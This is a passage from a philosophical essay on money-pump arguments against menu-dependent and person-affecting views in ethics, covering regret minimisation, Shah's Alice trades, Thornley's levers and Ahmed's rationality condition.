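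She has now paid 0.2 to end up with the order she started with. If w₃ keeps disappearing and returning, she will keep paying, which makes this a money pump. Both w₁ and w₂ were available all along, so someone with a fixed ranking of the two would have switched at most once.

A defender of menu-dependence can reply that w₃ never left the menu. If the agent knows on Tuesday that w₃ will be available again on Wednesday, she can still get it by waiting a day. She should therefore count it as an option on Tuesday too, and if she does, she keeps w₁ and pays nothing.

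This is a good reply to the pump when she foresees the change. If she does not, she pays twice, but an exploiter who knows more than his victim can take money from almost anyone. A man with ordinary preferences might sell his umbrella on a sunny morning and buy it back at a loss when it rains. Hammond (2022) returned to his theorem in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. The title emphasizes what the agent can predict, and she could not have predicted her regret on Tuesday. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond 2026) is about decision trees that can grow in ways the agent could not fully model in advance.

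She would also learn to expect w₃ to return. Suppose she thinks on Tuesday that it will return with probability p. If she switches to w₂, the harm will be 0.1 if w₃ does not return, and 1.2 if it does and she switches back. The expected harm is 0.1 + 1.1p, compared with 1 if she keeps w₁, so she switches only if p is below about 0.82. After a few rounds her p would be above that, and she would stop paying.

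The reply does not help when she foresees that an option will disappear for good. Suppose she knows on Monday that w₃ will disappear that night, and that on Tuesday she can switch between w₁ and w₂ for free. If she orders w₁, she will switch to w₂ on Tuesday. But on Monday, while w₃ is available, she thinks w₂ contains a harm of 4. So if someone offers to make her order for w₁ final in exchange for an extra harm of 0.5, she accepts, because the total harm is then only 1.5. She could have had w₁ without the extra harm by leaving her order alone, but she accepts it to stop herself from doing what she knows she will want to do on Tuesday.

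Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, build a pump with this structure. It applies to someone who now prefers X to Y, but knows that she will find Y at least as good as X once she learns whether some proposition is true, whichever way it turns out. She will pay a little to keep X and avoid learning the answer. They prove, on modest assumptions, that anyone who would rather bet on known odds than unknown ones is sometimes in this position. Their agent uses a restricted form of backward induction, in which she need only expect herself to choose rationally at nodes she can reach without having chosen irrationally. The reversal in their argument comes from learning whether the proposition is true, while the reversal on Tuesday comes from the loss of w₃, but in both cases the agent can foresee the reversal and pays to avoid it.

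They also have a version for naive and myopic choosers, which applies to the order for Friday. Suppose the agent starts on Monday with an order for w₂ that comes with a small gift. She swaps both for w₁, because w₂ contains so much harm while w₃ is available. On Tuesday, when w₃ is no longer available, she swaps w₁ for w₂ and ends up with her original order minus the gift.

### Whether lost options still count

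The agent could avoid these losses by continuing to count w₃ after it is no longer available. On Tuesday she would still think that w₂ contains a harm of 4, so she would keep w₁ without paying anyone to stop her from switching. She would end with w₁ in every order of the two-step choices. This violates Hammond's consistency premise, because she would choose w₂ from the same two worlds if w₃ had never been available.

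If complaints are the reason for menu-dependence, there is some reason to count lost options. Suppose the rich couple who want to spend their money on themselves lock it all away in a trust before they conceive a child. By the time they decide whether to have the child, they are poor. If only the remaining options counted, they could escape the child's complaint by setting up the trust.

But it is hard to say how far back to go. The couple might also be poor because they turned down better-paid careers at twenty, and few people would think this gives their child a complaint. Someone who counts lost options needs a principle for when the menu starts, and the harm-minimising view does not include one.

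Researchers who study regret have the same problem. The farmer who minimises her largest regret would plant barley if rice were also an option, and wheat if it were not. Suppose she plans to plant barley, but the rice merchant then leaves town, so she can no longer plant rice. She keeps to her plan if she still counts what rice would have earned when she works out her regrets, and switches to wheat if she doesn't.

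Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that earlier work, such as Takashi Hayashi's in 2011, left forgone opportunities out of the menu. That seems reasonable, because regret compares a choice with its alternatives, and a forgone opportunity is no longer an alternative. Halpern and Leung include forgone opportunities to explain some common patterns of behaviour. They also work out when including them guarantees a form of dynamic consistency, roughly that a plan that was best at the start stays best later.

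A sophisticated regret minimiser reasons backwards and rules out plans that she would not carry out. She must also decide whether to still measure regret against those plans, a question Halpern and Leung raised in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013). Hayashi measured regret only against the plans she would carry out, while Halpern and Leung think one can justify either menu. The question does not arise for someone with a fixed ranking, but it leaves a regret minimiser with more than one defensible answer to the same problem.

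*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives a dynamically consistent form of minimax regret from axioms about choice. In this form, a single probability distribution governs part of the agent's uncertainty and can be inferred from her choices, so she has some idea of the odds.

### A pump for person-affecting intuitions

Many people think we should make people happier but have no reason to create happy people. Rohin Shah's forum post *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* applies this intuition to a series of trades. Alice does not exist in World 1. She is slightly happy in World 2 and very happy in World 3, and everything else is the same.

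| Trade | Payment | Reason to accept |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 to World 2 | receive $0.01 | Creating Alice is neutral, so the cent decides |
| World 2 to World 3 | pay $1.00 | Alice will exist, and this makes her happier |
| World 3 to World 1 | receive $0.01 | Her absence is neutral, so the cent decides |

One ends up back in World 1, having lost $0.98. Giving some weight to the creation of happy people does not necessarily prevent such losses. Suppose Alice's life in World 3 is worth 2 units but counts for only a tenth of that when the choice determines whether she exists. One would then move to World 2 for nothing, give up 1 unit to move to World 3, and accept half a unit to return to World 1.

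Shah says that the argument is about people who judge each trade separately. Someone who saw all three coming could refuse one of them. But a different pump works even with foresight. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed one in which a person who reasons backwards stops at the first step, so that nothing depends on what she expects to do after a mistake. A version of it for Alice's case goes like this:

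| Step | Take this | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | World 1 and 1 cent | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | World 3 | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | World 2 and 3 cents | World 1 and 2 cents |

At step 3 she would choose World 2, because it comes with an extra cent and Alice's existence is neutral. At step 2 she would therefore choose World 3, since making Alice very happy is worth much more than 3 cents. So at step 1 she is choosing between World 3 and World 1 with a cent, and she chooses World 1 with the cent. She could have had 2 cents in World 1 by going on twice and choosing World 1 at step 3.

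Both pumps depend on comparisons that form a cycle. In the comments on Shah's post, one participant shows how four families of person-affecting views avoid his:

| View | Trade it can refuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism, on which only people who exist now count | The second | Alice does not exist yet |
| Actualism about people | The third | If one refuses it, Alice will exist, so her happiness counts |
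| Necessitarianism | The second | Alice will not exist whatever one does |
| Harm-minimising view | The first | World 2 harms Alice, who could have been in World 3 |

If the harm-minimiser does not know that World 3 will be available, she accepts the first trade and finds out too late that she has done some harm.

Timing matters for the presentist too. If the second trade comes after Alice's birth, he will accept it, because by then she exists. He can then refuse the third. But if he foresees this, he should refuse the first trade, because he would end up paying a dollar for the happiness of someone who does not yet count. One critic in the discussion finds it unreasonable to change one's mind just because time has passed, and to act now to frustrate one's own later choices.

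Another participant answers with a more familiar case. A woman would like to have a child if she could be a mediocre parent, but she would rather have no child than do all the work of being a good parent. She knows that if she had a child, she ought to be a good parent, so she remains childless. Her choice seems reasonable, and it frustrates nobody's plans but her own. The presentist's version, in which the child's interests begin to count only at birth, is harder to accept than hers, in which she knows from the start what she would owe the child.

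Shah grants that many views in the philosophical literature avoid the pump, and says that his target was what most people think before they read that literature. The pump is a good reason to give up the simple intuition, but it is no reason to prefer a fixed ranking to a consistent, menu-dependent person-affecting view.

### The levers and the enquiring friend

Elliott Thornley argues against person-affecting views without using money. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024), he distinguishes narrow views, on which one may create the worse-off of two possible people, from wide views, on which one may not.

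His argument against narrow views starts with a choice between creating Amy with a welfare of 1 and creating Bobby with a welfare of 100. Narrow views permit either. He then adds a third option, creating both with 10 each. Creating only Amy now looks wrong, because she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too. Creating both also looks wrong, because Bobby would lose 90 so that Amy could have a mediocre life. If creating only Bobby is the one permissible choice, adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create only Amy.

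Thornley compares this to an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the alternative is blueberry. The waiter returns to say there is also cherry, and Morgenbesser switches to blueberry. If permissions worked this way, a waiter could oblige a diner to order a particular dish by adding others that it would be wrong to order.

A defender of narrow views can reply that the waiter has private information about what is available. People with such information can often force us to reconsider, and that isn't strange. For example, a friend who tells us that the bridge is closed changes which route we ought to take. A diner who expects the waiter to come back can also take this into account from the start.

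The reply is right that having one's hand forced is not absurd in itself. But unlike news of a closed bridge, which bears on the route we had planned to take, news of the third option gives us no information about how Amy's life would go in the first option. The private information matters only if permissibility depends on the menu, which Thornley questions. A better reply is that the joke is a poor comparison, since Morgenbesser's order violates α, while the permissions for Amy and Bobby violate only β. Fixed comparisons are enough to produce these permissions, because creating both is better than creating only Amy, and creating only Bobby is better than creating both.

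The argument against wide views uses two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy with a welfare of 1. Pulling the second prevents the creation of Bobby, who would otherwise have a welfare of 100. If someone has tied the levers together, one can only pull both or neither, and wide views imply that it is wrong to pull both. Now cut the rope, so that one decides about the first lever and then about the second. Thornley makes three assumptions:

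- Pulling both levers is wrong whether or not they are tied together.
- Pulling the first lever is not wrong.
- Whether it is wrong to pull the second lever does not depend on what one did with the first.

The first two assumptions imply that it is wrong to pull the second lever after pulling the first. Given the third, it is then wrong to pull the second lever whether or not one has pulled the first. So one is required to create Bobby, which contradicts person-affecting views.

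Each kind of chooser can avoid the problem in a different way. A myopic chooser can say that the rope matters. A sophisticated chooser can say that it is wrong to create Amy because one might later fail to create Bobby. This is hard to believe, especially if Amy's welfare would be 99. A resolute chooser can say that creating Amy makes it wrong not to create Bobby.

Thornley tests the resolute answer by imagining a friend who asks for advice about having a child. On that answer, we would have to ask about her past before advising her. If she already has a child with a worse life than this one would have, she must have this one. If she once declined to have a child whose life would have been better, she must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

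A defender of wide views can say that the friend's past matters only through what she can still do. Before anyone touches the levers, it is wrong to plan to create only Amy, because one could create only Bobby. Once Amy's creation is certain, creating only Bobby is no longer possible, and one may either create him as well or not. The time to object to the use of the first lever was before using it. The friend can therefore answer her question without reviewing her past.

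A sequence of choices seems to me the wrong place to look for a contradiction in menu-dependent preferences, but it does reveal a drawback. Someone who pulls one lever on Monday with no particular plan, and the other on Tuesday, has created only Amy without doing anything wrong on Tuesday. Creating only Amy would have been wrong if she could have pulled both levers at once.

### What exploitation proves

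Gustafsson argues that money pumps should be taken seriously because it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He adds that rationality should not be a matter of luck, so preferences that would lead to exploitation in some possible situation are irrational even if nobody ever meets the exploiter. On this view, one cannot defend the harm-minimiser by pointing out that few people offer such trades.

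His arguments also assume what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the parts of the tree an agent can still reach bear on what it is rational for her to do. This is close to Hammond's consistency premise. Resolute choosers deny separability, as does anyone who thinks options that are no longer available still matter to the choice.

*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects six accounts of resolute choice. If the resolute agent follows her plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, she acts against her own preference. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she avoids the money pump by giving up the preferences the pump was meant to discredit. If the plan leaves her unable to do anything else, she has a way of binding herself that the original decision tree did not contain. And if she cares about sticking to plans for its own sake, Gustafsson asks why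 she should once her reasons for making the plan no longer apply, since a lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

This is convincing about the guest who wants a second glass of wine, but less convincing about people's complaints. A parent who has gambled away the school fees cannot dismiss his daughter's complaint on the grounds that the money is a sunk cost. Gustafsson accepts that his argument needs a substantive restriction on what it is rational to care about, and the two sides disagree about whether that restriction covers lost options.

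An agent can also avoid exploitation without having a fixed ranking. In *On money pumps* (2001), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally define invulnerability to pumps and show that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions to derive a single ordering. So even if every exploitable agent is irrational, it does not follow that every rational agent has a fixed ranking.

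Ahmed asks what we could say to an agent that would give her a reason, by her own standards, to change. He answers that her choices are rational if no tree could lead her to an outcome that she would not have chosen from all the outcomes available at the start. If T* is the set of outcomes in a tree T, and C*(T) is the set of outcomes her choices might lead to, the condition is:

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*) for every tree T

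Hammond requires the two sets to be equal, which Ahmed thinks is too strong. Suppose a committee would be happy with any of three candidates but has to eliminate them in stages, and always eliminates the last in alphabetical order. One candidate never gets the job, which may be unfair, but the committee always gets someone it wanted.

Ahmed's condition implies γ but neither α nor β. It allows the permissions in the lake case and in Horton's case of the collapsing building, but the harm-minimising view violates it. If the agent first chooses between the menus {w₁, w₂} and {w₂, w₃}, she will pick w₂ from either, although w₁ is the only world she would accept from all three. Frick's permissions also violate the condition. If the first choice is between {A, A+} and {A+, E}, the agent may end up with A+ from the first menu and must end up with E from the second, although only A is permissible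 from the full menu.

Both results assume that a choice from {w₁, w₂} is the same choice whether or not w₃ was once available, because Ahmed's choice function depends only on the options that remain. An agent who still takes w₃ into account would go to the first menu and take w₁. She would then get what she wanted from every tree, but two people choosing between the same worlds might have to choose differently because of an option that only one of them had turned down.
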